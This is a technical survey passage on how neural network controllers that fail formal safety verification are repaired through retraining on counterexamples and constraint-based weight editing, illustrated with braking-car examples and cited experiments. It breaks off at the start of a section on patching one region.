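# Verification-guided repair and retraining of neural network controllers

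## How a neural controller fails verification, and what counts as a repair

A neural network controller steers a physical system such as a car, a drone or a spacecraft. It takes the system's current state, such as position and speed, and outputs an action, such as how hard to brake. Engineers often train these networks by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network by trial and error to increase a reward. A high average reward does not rule out rare, serious failures, so researchers in formal verification try to prove mathematically that the controlled system never reaches an unsafe state. This proof often fails for trained networks. Verification-guided repair methods then use whatever the failed proof located to change the controller until a proof succeeds, while keeping as much of its trained behaviour as possible.

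### The closed loop and its reachable set

The controller and the physical system form a closed loop: each action changes the state, and the next action depends on the changed state. With time cut into steps, the loop obeys

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)))

where x(t) is the state at step t, π is the controller (the "policy" in reinforcement learning), and f is a model of the dynamics, which gives the next state for any state and action.

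As an example, suppose a neural controller brakes a car that is approaching a stationary obstacle. The state consists of the distance p to the obstacle in metres and the speed v in metres per second. Every half second, the controller sets a braking rate b between 0 (coasting) and 5 m/s² and holds it until the next step. While the car is moving, each step changes p to p − 0.5v + 0.125b and v to v − 0.5b.

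The specification states formally what must hold. For the car, p must never drop below zero from any state in a chosen initial set. Requirements that unfold over time need a richer language. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) describes linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, and signal temporal logic, which attaches numerical thresholds and time windows to them. A formula in signal temporal logic also has a robustness score, which is positive when a trajectory satisfies the formula, negative when it violates it, and larger in size the wider the margin. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland et al., 2023) uses signal temporal logic for an underwater vehicle that scans a pipe, requiring its distance coordinate to stay between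 10 and 50 at every moment of the next 30 seconds.

An initial set usually contains infinitely many states, so a verifier propagates whole sets through the loop instead of simulating each state. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) defines these sets recursively. R(0) is the initial set, and R(t+1) contains every state that the loop can reach in one step from some state in R(t). Together these sets make up the reachable set. The controller meets a safety specification if no R(t) contains an unsafe state, and it meets a reach-avoid specification if the last R(t) also lies entirely inside the goal.

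At 10 m/s the car travels 5 m between two decisions, so a verifier that checked only the endpoints could miss a collision with a narrow obstacle. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, therefore compute a "tube" of all the states that the system passes through during each step. They also use a test that extends the result of a finite computation to unlimited time. Once all the states reachable at one step lie inside the set from the step before, later steps can't add any new states.

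### What a sound but incomplete verifier can answer

Kresse and colleagues note that computing exact reachable sets is undecidable for sufficiently general hybrid systems, meaning that no algorithm can do it for all of them. Hybrid systems mix continuous motion with discrete switching. Verifiers instead compute an over-approximation, which is a set of simple shape, often a box, that contains every reachable state and usually some states that the system never reaches. The real loop is safe if this set contains no unsafe states. It may also be safe when the set contains some, because the system may never reach them.

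This makes the verifier sound but incomplete. Lu and colleagues define a verifier as sound if, whenever it accepts a region of initial states, every trajectory from that region satisfies the specification. It is incomplete if it rejects at least one region from which every trajectory satisfies the specification. The verifier therefore returns either "proved" or "not proved", and a controller that is "not proved" may be safe or unsafe.

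A counterexample is a concrete state or trajectory that violates the specification. It is real if the actual loop produces the violation and spurious if only the over-approximation does. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) defines this distinction for a network taken alone. Suppose the specification requires the network's output N(x) to be at most a constant c, and a simpler network N̄ satisfies N̄(x) ≥ N(x) on all the inputs in question. An input with N̄(x) > c is then a counterexample for the simpler network, and it is spurious for the original if N(x) ≤ c.

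The usual test for a closed loop is simulation. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) applies it to a falsifier, a tool that searches for violations without attempting a proof. The procedure runs each candidate violation in a simulator of the actual system. If the resulting trajectory avoids the unsafe states, the procedure marks the candidate as spurious, removes it from the initial set and searches again. Simulation can confirm a violation, but it cannot show that a whole region is safe, because a failing state may lie between the sampled ones.

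The share of initial states left undecided varies widely between systems. Lu and colleagues divided the initial states of their underwater vehicle into 2,000 small regions, ran Verisig, a sound but incomplete verifier, on each, and simulated 100 trajectories per region. Verisig proved 141 regions safe, and simulations found real failures in 896. The remaining 963, almost half, were undecided, with neither a proof nor a known failure. On Mountain Car, a standard benchmark in which a car must climb out of a valley, the same procedure proved 366 of 900 regions safe, found real failures in 523, and left only 11 undecided. A count of failed proofs can therefore be a fair measure of unsafe behaviour on one system but a very poor one on another.

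### Three causes of a failed proof

A proof can fail because the controller is unsafe, because the verifier's bounds are too loose, or because the dynamics model or the specification is wrong. The verifier can return the same output in all three cases, but each needs a different remedy.

Repair is meant for unsafe controllers. In this case, the counterexample is real, a better action was available at some point before the violation, and a changed controller can take that action.

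Loose bounds can make verification fail for a controller that needs no change. Everett and colleagues describe a common case, in which the verifier first bounds the actions that the network can output anywhere in the current set, then applies both extremes at every state in the set. Suppose a car starts at 10 m/s between 11 and 20 m from an obstacle, and its controller coasts at 20 m, brakes fully at 11 m or closer, and increases the braking linearly in between. This car stops in time from every starting point. But the verifier bounds the braking rate between 0 and 5 m/s² and pairs the weakest braking with the closest distance, so it considers a car that coasts at 11 m. Half a second later, that car would be 6 m from the obstacle, still moving at 10 m/s, and unable to stop in time. This counterexample is spurious because the real controller never coasts at 11 m.

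Cutting the initial set into slices removes the false alarm without changing the controller. With five slices of 1.8 m each, the nearest runs from 11 to 12.8 m, and within it the controller always brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The worst pairing of position and braking now leaves the car 6.5 m away at 8 m/s, and it needs 6.4 m to stop from that speed. Everett and colleagues, who also leave the controller unchanged, combine such slicing with bounds that tie the action to the measurement behind it. They compute these bounds by bound propagation, which passes upper and lower limits through the network layer by layer. They report a fivefold reduction in conservatism compared with the best earlier method, in 150 times less computing time.

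Changing the controller can also sometimes make a proof succeed despite loose bounds. Kresse and colleagues trained a controller for a simulated car that had to pass two obstacles. None of 1,000 simulated runs showed unsafe behaviour, but their verifier found an intersection with the unsafe set at the third time step. Their repair procedure changed the action in 39 small cells of the state space, and the proof then succeeded. Sampled runs almost never entered several of those cells. Kresse and colleagues leave open whether the failures there were real but rare or existed only in the over-approximation. Such a repair may obtain a certificate by changing behaviour that was never wrong, so the size of the change matters even more.

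The remaining cause is an inaccurate model of the system around the controller. A model with more sensor noise or disturbance than the real system meets will enlarge the reachable set and can block a proof even when the real system is safe. An overly optimistic model is more dangerous because an unsafe controller can pass verification. If the car is modeled as braking at 5 m/s², a controller that brakes fully from 10 m/s when the obstacle is 11 m away will pass. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 12.5 m to stop and hits the obstacle.

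Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, encountered this error on hardware. They trained neural controllers to steer a small racing car through hallways using LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams, and used Verisig to verify that the car stays at least 0.3 m from the walls over seven seconds of driving. The model assumed that every beam returns the true distance, but on the real car, reflective surfaces caused faulty readings on some beams. With those surfaces covered, the verified controllers drove safely in roughly 90% of runs, and LiDAR faults caused the remaining crashes. With the surfaces uncovered, the car crashed more often. Repairing the controllers against the original model could not have helped, because they already satisfied the safety property in that model. Ivanov and colleagues then reproduced the fault patterns in simulation, which made handling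 the faults a control problem, but the reinforcement learning algorithms they tried could not produce a robust controller.

Later work on the same car corrected the model and left the controller unchanged. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a noise model learned from real LiDAR scans and a "denoiser" that filters the readings before they reach the original controller. With both in the loop, verification succeeded for a right-hand turn from a 20 cm range of starting positions.

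Specifications go wrong in a similar way. If the initial set for the car includes a start at 9 m and 10 m/s, no controller can satisfy the specification, so the engineer has to shrink the initial set or fit stronger brakes.

### The losing set

A car travelling at 10 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 m to stop. Suppose it is 14 m from an obstacle and the controller coasts for one half-second step. The car has not hit anything, but it is now 9 m away, still at 10 m/s, and can no longer stop in time. Even under full braking, it hits the obstacle about 1.4 seconds later at a little over 3 m/s. The mistake was the decision to coast, almost 1.9 seconds before the impact. The collision became unavoidable 0.4 seconds into that step, when the car passed the 10 m mark.

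A check that covers only the next state misses this. Coasting from 14 m leads to 9 m, and coasting again leads to 4 m. Neither step ends in a collision, so the check passes both. The check first rejects coasting at 4 m, where another half-second of it would hit the obstacle. By then half a second of full braking would hit it too, so no safe action is left.

The check does not account for the losing set, which is the set of states from which no sequence of actions can avoid a later violation. For this car, it consists of the collision states and the states with p < v²/10. A one-step check is enough if it rejects every action that leads into the losing set, because it then rejects coasting at 14 m. The correction is small. Braking at 1 m/s² during that half second leaves the car 9.125 m away at 9.5 m/s, with a stopping distance of 9.025 m, so full braking afterwards can still prevent a collision.

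The losing set is every state outside the largest controlled invariant set, a general definition that Kresse and colleagues take from control theory. A set of states is controlled invariant if, at every state in it, some available action keeps the system out of the unsafe states during the coming step and leaves it inside the set at the end of the step. A controller that always takes such an action keeps the system in the set forever. The losing set depends on the dynamics and the available actions, so retraining the network does not change it. If the car's brakes were half as strong, for example, the boundary would move from v²/10 to v²/5.

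For a car and one obstacle, the boundary is a one-line formula. Most systems have no known formula, and computing the set exactly runs into the same undecidability as exact reachability. Closed-loop repair is difficult largely because a violation shows only where the trajectory ended, while the action that needs changing may lie any number of steps earlier, just outside the unknown boundary.

### The repair problem

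Let π be the trained controller, φ the specification, X₀ the initial set, and c a cost that measures how far a new controller π′ departs from the old one. The repair problem is then:

minimise c(π, π′) over all permitted controllers π′

subject to: the closed loop of f and π′ satisfies φ from every state in X₀

Without the cost function, repair would be ordinary controller design, and an engineer could meet a pure safety specification with a car that never moves. The cost function makes the solution depend on an existing controller that was trained for a purpose.

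Researchers define the constraint differently. In the version that Lu and colleagues attribute to the earlier repair literature, every trajectory must have a non-negative robustness score. Kresse and colleagues require that a sound verifier be able to certify π′. This is stricter because the verifier is incomplete and cannot certify some controllers that meet the specification, so a repair may have to move further from the original to find one that passes. *Safe-by-Repair* (2021) treats a narrower problem, in which a controller has a safety guarantee on one set of states but a known counterexample outside it. The repair must fix that counterexample, keep the guarantee and stay as close as possible to the original network.

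The constraint may also have no solution, as when the initial set overlaps the losing set. Lu and colleagues point to a less obvious obstacle: the same network parameters determine the trajectories from every initial state, so fixing some trajectories can break others.

"As little change as possible" has several meanings, and they do not agree with one another.

- **Weights.** The distance between the old and new network parameters is easy to compute but predicts behaviour badly. When Lu and colleagues tried to repair the underwater vehicle by gradient steps, even their smallest step size pushed at least one previously safe initial state into failure.
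- **Actions.** The average difference between old and new outputs over the state space describes behaviour directly. An average can still hide a large change in a small region.
- **Share of states affected.** This is the fraction of the state space on which the controller acts differently at all.
- **Trajectories.** Some methods compare the paths that the old and new controllers produce from the same start, which captures how small differences in action build up.
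- **Reward.** The original training objective shows whether the controller still does its job. It gives almost no weight to states that the system rarely visits.

Results from Kresse and colleagues on adaptive cruise control, where a car must not run into the slower vehicle ahead, show how far these measures can diverge. Given the exact losing set, their own procedure changed the controller's action in 8.2% of states, with a mean change of 0.036. Retraining a conventional network on the failures that a verifier had found gave the same mean change but affected 47.8% of states, almost six times the share. The networks were of different kinds and began with different faults, so these figures can't be used to rank the methods. Across five controllers repaired with Kresse and colleagues' procedure, the mean reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. Those controllers had been colliding, and a repair that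 stops collisions can raise the reward even as it moves the controller away from its old behaviour.

The main types of repair method differ in what they change and how much their guarantees cover. A closed-loop guarantee holds only for the dynamics model used to prove it.

| Method family | What it changes | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on counterexamples | Potentially every weight in the network | Nothing by itself; a verifier must check the result, and the cycle may never end |
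| Editing the network under constraints | Selected weights, or a patch that alters the output in one region of inputs | Correct outputs on the listed inputs or regions, without a proof about the closed loop |
| Repair over several steps with reachable sets | Actions in chosen regions of the state space | Safety from the whole initial set, for a fixed number of steps or for all time |
| Training on bounds of the reachable set | All weights, during training | A better chance that a later proof succeeds; the proof itself is a separate step |
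| Training with a barrier certificate (a function whose sign separates reachable states from unsafe ones) | The controller and the certificate together | Safety for all time, once a verifier confirms the certificate's conditions |
| Replacement by a decision tree or short program | The whole controller | Whatever a verifier proves about the replacement, which may perform worse than the network |
| Shielding | Nothing in the network; a monitor overrides unsafe actions while the system runs | Safety as long as the monitor's own reasoning is sound and it always has a safe action to substitute |

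## Retraining on counterexamples

A failed proof can supply training data. The engineer finds states where the controller goes wrong, decides what it should have done there, trains the network further on those corrections and runs the verifier again. In program synthesis, which generates programs automatically from specifications, researchers call this cycle counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). A learner proposes a candidate, a verifier returns an input on which it fails, and the learner tries again. For a neural controller, one round runs as follows:

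1. Search for violations with a verifier, or with a falsifier, which is usually faster but cannot prove that none remain.
2. Collect the failing states or trajectories.
3. Attach a better action to each failing state, or a penalty to the action that the controller chose.
4. Fine-tune the network, which means continuing its training on these examples, usually mixed with examples of behaviour worth keeping.
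5. Search again, and stop when the verifier succeeds.

Any proof comes from the verifier's last run. Lu and colleagues write that existing methods for repairing a controller over its whole initial set cannot guarantee an outcome, because a round of fine-tuning can break behaviour that was correct.

### Where the corrected labels come from

A controller's failures don't come with a correct answer, unlike those of an image classifier that misreads a slightly altered photograph of a cat, where the correct label is still "cat". The car from the previous section travels at 10 m/s, coasts at 14 m from the obstacle, coasts again at 9 m and crashes. From 9 m onwards, no action can prevent the collision. If the training set pairs only the 9 m and 4 m states with full braking, the network can learn both examples perfectly and still coast at 14 m. The useful example is the state at 14 m, paired with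 braking of 1 m/s² or more.

Fine-tuning can at best make the network reproduce its training labels, so poor labels limit the repair however well training goes. These labels can come from several sources.

An expert is a trusted reference controller that gives the right action in any state. Relying on one makes sense when the network exists only to save memory or computing time and the slower original is still available. Otherwise there is usually no expert, and an engineer who had one might deploy it instead of the network.

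A safe fallback is a fixed emergency action. For the car, this is full braking, which avoids the collision from any state outside the losing set. Using this action as the label takes little computation, but it changes the controller more than necessary. At 14 m, for example, the controller learns to brake at 5 m/s² when 1 m/s² would be enough.

An optimiser can look for a smaller correction by trying many alternative action sequences in simulation, at a much higher computing cost.

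A score can also replace the label. Signal temporal logic defines one, called robustness, which is computed by following the structure of the formula. For the condition "distance greater than 5", the score at any moment is the distance minus 5. "And" takes the lower of two scores, "not" reverses the sign, "always" takes the lowest score over the time window, and "eventually" takes the highest. If a car must always stay more than 5 m behind another, and the measured distances are 12, 8, 4 and 7 m, the trajectory scores −1. Reinforcement learning can use this score as a reward and find better actions by trial and error. But the score of an "always" formula depends only on the worst moment of the trajectory, and it does not identify which earlier action led to that moment.

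### Searching for better actions in simulation

*AutoRepair* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2023) combines the robustness score with an optimiser. It simulates the system and computes the score of each run. If the score is negative, it finds the interval in which the violation occurs and searches for a replacement control signal that starts no later than the violation starts and stops no later than the violation stops. The correction can therefore start well before the failure, as it must for the braking car.

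Each candidate correction has six parameters: its start time, its end time and four points that determine its shape. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines candidates, searches for corrections that raise the robustness score and stay close to the original signal. The simulation then runs again with the correction in place, and the original controller takes over once the correction ends. If a new violation appears later in the run, the method repairs it too. When the whole run is safe, the method adds its states and corrected actions to the retraining data.

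These two goals conflict, so the search returns a set of trade-offs and the engineer needs a rule for picking one. Lyu and colleagues compared three rules on six controllers, two each for adaptive cruise control, an engine's air-to-fuel ratio and the water level in a tank. They sampled 10,000 runs of each controller for retraining and 1,000 for testing. The table gives the share of test runs that were safe.

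| Controller | Before repair | Smallest safety margin | Smallest change to the action | Random safe correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control 1 | 97.4% | 76.0% | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Cruise control 2 | 84.1% | 96.7% | 81.9% | 72.3% |
| Air-to-fuel ratio 1 | 85.4% | 83.7% | 96.3% | 99.6% |
| Air-to-fuel ratio 2 | 85.5% | 91.9% | 81.5% | 90.3% |
| Water tank 1 | 84.0% | 85.8% | 85.9% | 92.5% |
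| Water tank 2 | 97.7% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.1% |

Every correction in the training data was safe in simulation, yet each rule made two of the six controllers less safe. On the second cruise controller, changing only the rule raised the result from 72.3% to 96.7%. A correction with a tiny safety margin leaves no room for error when the network imitates it. This might explain why the first cruise controller collapsed under the rule that produces such corrections, but the same rule gave the best result on the second. Lyu and colleagues suspect that the quality of the retraining also played a part. They report one rate per combination, with no spread over repeated training runs, so chance may account for some of the differences.

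An engineer could still have picked the best rule before testing, because the rule that scored best on the retraining runs also scored best on the test runs for all six controllers. Repair mostly did not worsen other measures of performance. For example, the second cruise controller covered almost the same distance after repair, though one of the air-to-fuel controllers tracked its target less accurately.

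The search is slow, taking about 3 to 11 minutes on average to correct one failed run. The second cruise controller had 1,800 failed runs, which required nearly 12 days of computing on one machine.

AutoRepair gives no formal guarantee about the repaired controller. Even in its best result (99.6%), 4 of 1,000 sampled runs failed, and a perfect score would not be a proof because it would cover only the sampled runs. A proof requires verifying the retrained network separately, using a model of the dynamics through which a verifier can propagate sets. Lyu and colleagues chose a genetic algorithm because it needs no such model, only simulated runs.

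### From failing points to failing regions

A neural network that fails at one point usually fails at infinitely many points around it. *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2021) computes the exact regions containing all of these failing inputs and trains the network on the corners of those regions.

The method applies to networks built from ReLU neurons, which output zero if their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. The inputs to such a network therefore divide into regions, and within each region the output is a linear function of the input. The method pushes the input set through the network neuron by neuron. If the set produces both negative and positive inputs to a neuron, the method splits the set where the neuron's input is zero and continues with each part. At the last layer, it checks whether each part contains forbidden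 outputs. Because the network is linear on each part, the method can trace any forbidden outputs back to the exact inputs that cause them.

A controller with one neuron illustrates this. Suppose its braking rate at 10 m/s and distance p is 2 × ReLU(14.5 − p), and the specification requires at least 2 m/s² between 13 and 15 m. The neuron switches off at 14.5 m, which divides this range into two linear pieces. The braking rate is 29 − 2p between 13 and 14.5 m, falling below 2 m/s² beyond 13.5 m, and it is zero between 14.5 and 15 m. The unsafe region therefore runs from 13.5 to 15 m, and its two pieces have corners at 13.5, 14.5 and 15 m. The method gives each corner the closest safe output, a braking rate just above 2 m/s², and adds the three examples to the training data.

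In general, the training problem is

minimise over θ: Σᵢ max { L(N_θ(x), ŷ(x)) : x in Uᵢ } + Σⱼ L(N_θ(xⱼ), yⱼ)

where θ stands for the network's weights, N_θ(x) for its output, and L for a loss that grows with the gap between two outputs. Uᵢ is the unsafe input region for property i, and ŷ(x) is the corrected output. The second sum runs over the original training data and discourages the network from forgetting what it knew. The method also adds corners of the safe regions, with their existing outputs.

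When a single boundary separates safe from unsafe outputs, the worst violation lies at a corner, because the required correction varies linearly across each piece. With several boundaries, a piece can stretch from one boundary to another, and its corners may then need almost no correction while its middle needs a large one. Yang and colleagues argue that the worst violation always lies at a corner, so the corners can represent the whole region. This mistake can add extra rounds but cannot produce a false proof, because the method recomputes the unsafe regions after every round and stops only when none are left and performance is above a set threshold.

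The main test used networks for HorizontalCAS, a system that advises aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Yang and colleagues trained 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Each network scores five options: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to either side. Each of the three safety properties covers a box of inputs, such as another aircraft 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and approaching almost head-on, and requires that "clear of conflict" not receive the lowest score there. Eleven networks violated at least one property, and the method repaired all eleven. Nine repairs took at most three rounds and less than a minute, while the slowest took 14 rounds and 18 minutes. Accuracy fell for one network, by 0.31 percentage points, and rose for the other ten by up to 2.25. Some of that rise may come from the additional training on the original data.

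A controller trained by reinforcement learning has no set of correct actions to extend, so the method instead starts simulated episodes at the corners of the unsafe regions and penalizes the controller each time it takes a forbidden action. The controller has to find an alternative action itself. Yang and colleagues tried this on a simulated rocket that lands on a barge, with a controller of 100 neurons. Two properties, one for each side, require the controller to steer against the tilt when the rocket leans 6 to 20 degrees and keeps rotating the same way. They repaired three unsafe controllers five times each, and all 15 attempts ended with both properties proved, after two to six rounds that took 5 to 44 minutes in total. The average reward rose in 11 attempts and fell in four. Yang and colleagues call the losses trivial, but the largest was 16.5%, and the threshold would have allowed 20%.

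On the rocket, repairing one property sometimes broke the other. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the properties covering adjacent regions of the input space that require different actions, so a correction in one region also changes the network's behavior in the other. This never happened with the aircraft networks, whose regions are far apart. But the rocket's two regions are also separated, by 12 degrees of tilt, so a gap may not be enough to prevent it. Rechecking every property in every round caught the new violations here, but repairs to two properties could still undo each other indefinitely.

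Network size is another limit. Each neuron can double the number of sets, so n neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ of them. To reduce the work, Yang and colleagues first run a fast over-approximation and discard every set it proves safe. On the rocket controllers this made the analysis 4.7 times faster on average, but it still used 13 to 17 gigabytes of memory for a network of only 100 neurons.

These proofs also cover only single decisions. They establish that the controller steers against a tilt, but not that the rocket lands safely. Reaching a closed-loop guarantee this way would first require translating it into a rule for each individual state. For collision avoidance, that means knowing the losing set, the states from which a collision can no longer be avoided.

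### Whether the loop ever ends

The successful experiments leave open whether the loop must eventually stop. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, answer this for some models by writing repair as an optimisation problem:

minimise J(θ) subject to s(N_θ(x)) ≥ 0 for every x in X

J measures the loss of performance, for example by the training loss or the distance from the old weights. The function s is non-negative exactly when an output meets the specification, and X is the set of inputs that the specification covers. X is infinite, so the problem has infinitely many constraints, which makes it a robust optimisation problem. The repair loop solves a smaller problem that contains only the constraints for the counterexamples found so far. It then uses the verifier to search for another violation and adds any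 it finds as a new constraint.

If this loop stops, its result is optimal. The smaller problem has fewer constraints than the full one, so its best solution does at least as well on the repair objective as the best complete repair. Once the verifier finds no violation, that solution also satisfies the full problem. This argument assumes that each round solves its smaller problem exactly. Ordinary fine-tuning only lowers a loss, so it may leave even a listed counterexample uncorrected.

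Whether the loop stops depends on the model and on the inputs the specification covers. The results below assume the verifier always returns the worst violation, the input where s is lowest.

| Model | Inputs covered by the specification | Does the loop end? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, linear support vector machine, or deep network without non-linear neurons | A bounded region with flat sides | Always |
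| Single ReLU neuron or linear classifier | A box | Always, if the verifier returns a corner whenever a corner is among the worst violations |
| Neural network | A bounded set | Unknown |
| Neural network | An unbounded set | It can run for ever |

For the linear models, the specification must also be linear in the output. The worst violation then always lies at a corner of the input region. A region has finitely many corners, and the loop never needs to correct the same one twice, so it eventually runs out of counterexamples. The loop is also unnecessary here, because the constraints for all the corners can be written down at once. Boetius and colleagues used these constraints to repair linear regression models directly, with a higher success rate than two existing counterexample-guided methods. In a neural network, the worst violation can lie anywhere inside the region and can move whenever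 the weights change, so this argument for termination does not apply.

One example of an endless loop uses a small network that must keep a line, θ₁x + θ₂, at a height of at least 1 for every real number x. A flat line at height 1 would solve the problem, but the loop may choose a sloping one. A line with slope −1 and height 1 at the latest counterexample satisfies every constraint so far, but it drops to zero one unit further to the right. The verifier reports a violation there, the loop shifts the line to the right, and the process repeats. This cannot go on forever if the inputs are bounded, as they normally are for controllers, but it remains unknown whether the loop always terminates on bounded inputs.

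### Worst violation or first one found

Most verifiers stop at the first counterexample they find, and Boetius and colleagues prove that this can keep the repair loop running for ever, even for a linear model. Suppose the model outputs θ − x, which must be non-negative for all x between 0 and 1, and θ should be as close to zero as possible. The solution is θ = 1. A verifier that looks for the worst violation returns x = 1, and one correction completes the repair. A verifier that returns any violation might return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on towards 1/2. Each correction raises θ only enough to cover the latest counterexample, so θ stays below 1/2 and the repair never finishes.

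In practice, retraining on the first violation found has worked well. Boetius and colleagues repaired networks for image recognition, aircraft collision avoidance, particle collisions and database indexing, using both verifiers that find the worst violation and verifiers that stop at the first. They observed no endless loops. According to their conference talk, using the worst violation led to fewer rounds in 79% of the aircraft repairs, but finding it took so long that stopping at the first violation was faster overall in 97% of them. Falsifiers saved even more time. On the image network, a simple gradient-based attack found counterexamples about ten times faster than the verifier, and sometimes found worse violations. The verifier was then needed only for the last few rounds and the final proof.

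A closed-loop specification fits the same optimisation problem if x is the initial state and s is the robustness score of the resulting trajectory. However, Boetius and colleagues assume a verifier that finds a counterexample whenever one exists and otherwise proves that there is none. A closed-loop verifier that uses over-approximations may instead return spurious counterexamples, and retraining on them can keep changing a controller that was already safe.

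### Retraining until a closed-loop proof succeeds

In recent experiments on adaptive cruise control, Kresse and colleagues ran retraining loops with a closed-loop verifier. They gave the verifier the exact losing set, which is known for this system, so it could flag the decision that made a collision unavoidable instead of the collision itself. Each round trained the controller on the flagged failures and on safe examples of its old behaviour, and the loop repeated until the first successful proof.

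The loop reached a certificate for both conventional ReLU networks and controllers that assign one fixed action to each cell of a grid. On average, this took 25 seconds for the grid controllers and about 29 minutes (standard deviation 20 minutes) for the ReLU networks. The repair was large for the grid controllers, where retraining changed the action in 96.9% of states.

Without the losing set, Kresse and colleagues used STLGym, which turns signal temporal logic formulas into rewards, and continued reinforcement learning for 200,000 time steps. Some runs lost much of their reward, and none produced a controller that avoided every collision in simulation, so there was nothing to certify. The two experiments differed in both training algorithm and available information, so the failure can't be attributed to the reward alone. Still, the losing set removes the hardest part of labelling, because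 a mistake that shows up many steps later can be traced to a single wrong action in a known state.

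## Editing the network so that listed inputs are provably corrected

In constraint-based repair, an engineer writes each correction as a condition on the network's weights, such as "the output for this state must be at most 2", and a solver searches for weights that meet every condition. If the solver succeeds, the new network is guaranteed to give an acceptable output on every listed input, a guarantee that fine-tuning does not provide. The engineer still has to know which outputs are acceptable, so the labelling problem from the previous section remains.

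### Repairing the last layer with a linear program

In many controllers, the earlier layers turn the state into a list of numbers called features, and the last layer only computes a weighted sum of them. If the earlier layers stay fixed, each state's features don't change, so the output for a given state is a linear function of the last layer's weights.

Suppose a state has features (1, 2) and the weights are (1, 1). The output is 1 + 2 = 3, but the limit is 2. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes to the two weights, the smallest repair solves:

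minimise |Δ₁| + |Δ₂|

subject to: (1 + Δ₁) × 1 + (1 + Δ₂) × 2 ≤ 2

This is a linear program, which solvers can handle in polynomial time. The solution lowers the second weight to 0.5, which brings the output down to 2. Each further state adds more inequalities. If they conflict, the solver proves that no change to this layer can satisfy them all, whereas a failed fine-tuning run does not show whether other training settings would have worked.

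The program does not constrain the outputs for states that are not on the list. An unrelated state with features (1, 4) had an output of 5, and the same edit changes it to 3. Minimising the largest single weight change instead lowers both weights to 2/3, and this state's output becomes 3.33. The engineer can add a condition that keeps the output at 5, but the weights then have to become (−1, 1.5), which is a much larger change. The output for a third state with features (1, 1) then falls from 2 to 0.5.

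These side effects can be severe in real networks, even when the repair changes the weights as little as possible. In 2020, Goldberger and colleagues published a method that uses a verifier to find the smallest change to the output layer. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, tested digit-recognition networks that this method had repaired to change the labels of certain "watermark" images. Accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 96.8% to 87.5% when the repair covered one image, 57.1% for five and 6.7% for 25, which is worse than guessing among ten digits.

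### Editing an earlier layer

Earlier layers are harder to repair because changing a weight in front of a ReLU neuron changes both the neuron's output and the point at which it switches off. For example, the one-neuron controller from the previous section brakes at 2 × ReLU(14.5 − p) when the speed is 10 m/s and the distance is p. Raising 14.5 to 15 raises the braking rate at 14 m from 1 to 2 m/s² and moves the switch-off distance from 14.5 to 15 m. With many neurons, changing the weights can switch the output between different linear formulas, and finding a repair becomes NP-hard even for a single layer.

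Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, separate the two effects by running two copies of the network side by side. The activation copy keeps the original weights and determines which neurons are on. The value copy computes the output, and the repair changes only this copy. In the example, the value copy now computes 2 × (15 − p), but the neuron still switches off at 14.5 m. Since the repair cannot change where neurons switch on or off, the output is linear in the weights of any one layer of the value copy, and repairing that layer is again a linear program. As Fu and Li point out, a disadvantage is that the repaired function can have jumps. Here the braking rate drops from 1 m/s² to zero at 14.5 m.

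For a finite list of inputs, this method finds the smallest change to the chosen layer of the value copy that corrects them all, or proves that no such change exists. It supports all common activation functions, including smooth ones such as tanh, because the value copy replaces each function with its tangent at the original input.

With ReLU and other piecewise-linear functions, the method can also correct infinitely many inputs at once. The edit does not move the boundaries between the network's linear pieces, and on each piece the output stays within a convex set of allowed values if and only if it does at the corners. To guarantee at least 2 m/s² everywhere between 13 and 14 m, the solver can constrain the output at just the two endpoints.

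Repairing the first layer fails if the requirement is extended to 15 m. The neuron is off beyond 14.5 m, so no edit to the first layer of the value copy can change the output there, and the solver reports that the problem has no solution. Editing the last layer can still meet the requirement by adding a constant 2 m/s² to the output. But the car then brakes at 2 m/s² in every state where the neuron is off, even 100 m from the obstacle.

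Finding all the linear pieces and their corners takes the most computation. Sotoudeh and Thakur do this for lines through the input space of large networks and for two-dimensional slices of medium-sized ones. Most controllers take more than two inputs, so a guarantee on a slice covers only a small part of their state space.

Mixed-integer programming offers another way to edit an earlier layer, without a second copy of the network. The solver receives an on/off variable δ for each neuron whose state the edit might change, and for each listed input. If the neuron's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, four inequalities describe its output y:

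y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

Setting δ = 1 forces y = z, and setting δ = 0 forces y = 0. Everything else stays linear as long as the repair changes only one layer, because changing a second would multiply unknown weights by each other. The solver may have to try many combinations of the on/off variables, and the number of combinations can double with each added neuron or listed input.

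NNRepLayer uses this approach for robot controllers. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (Majd, Clark and colleagues, 2022) applies it to the controller of a lower-leg prosthesis. The method minimises the original training loss while enforcing safety constraints on the outputs, so the repaired layer must still fit the recorded data. Its guarantee covers only the listed samples, so a state between two samples can still violate a constraint.

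### Adding a patch to one region

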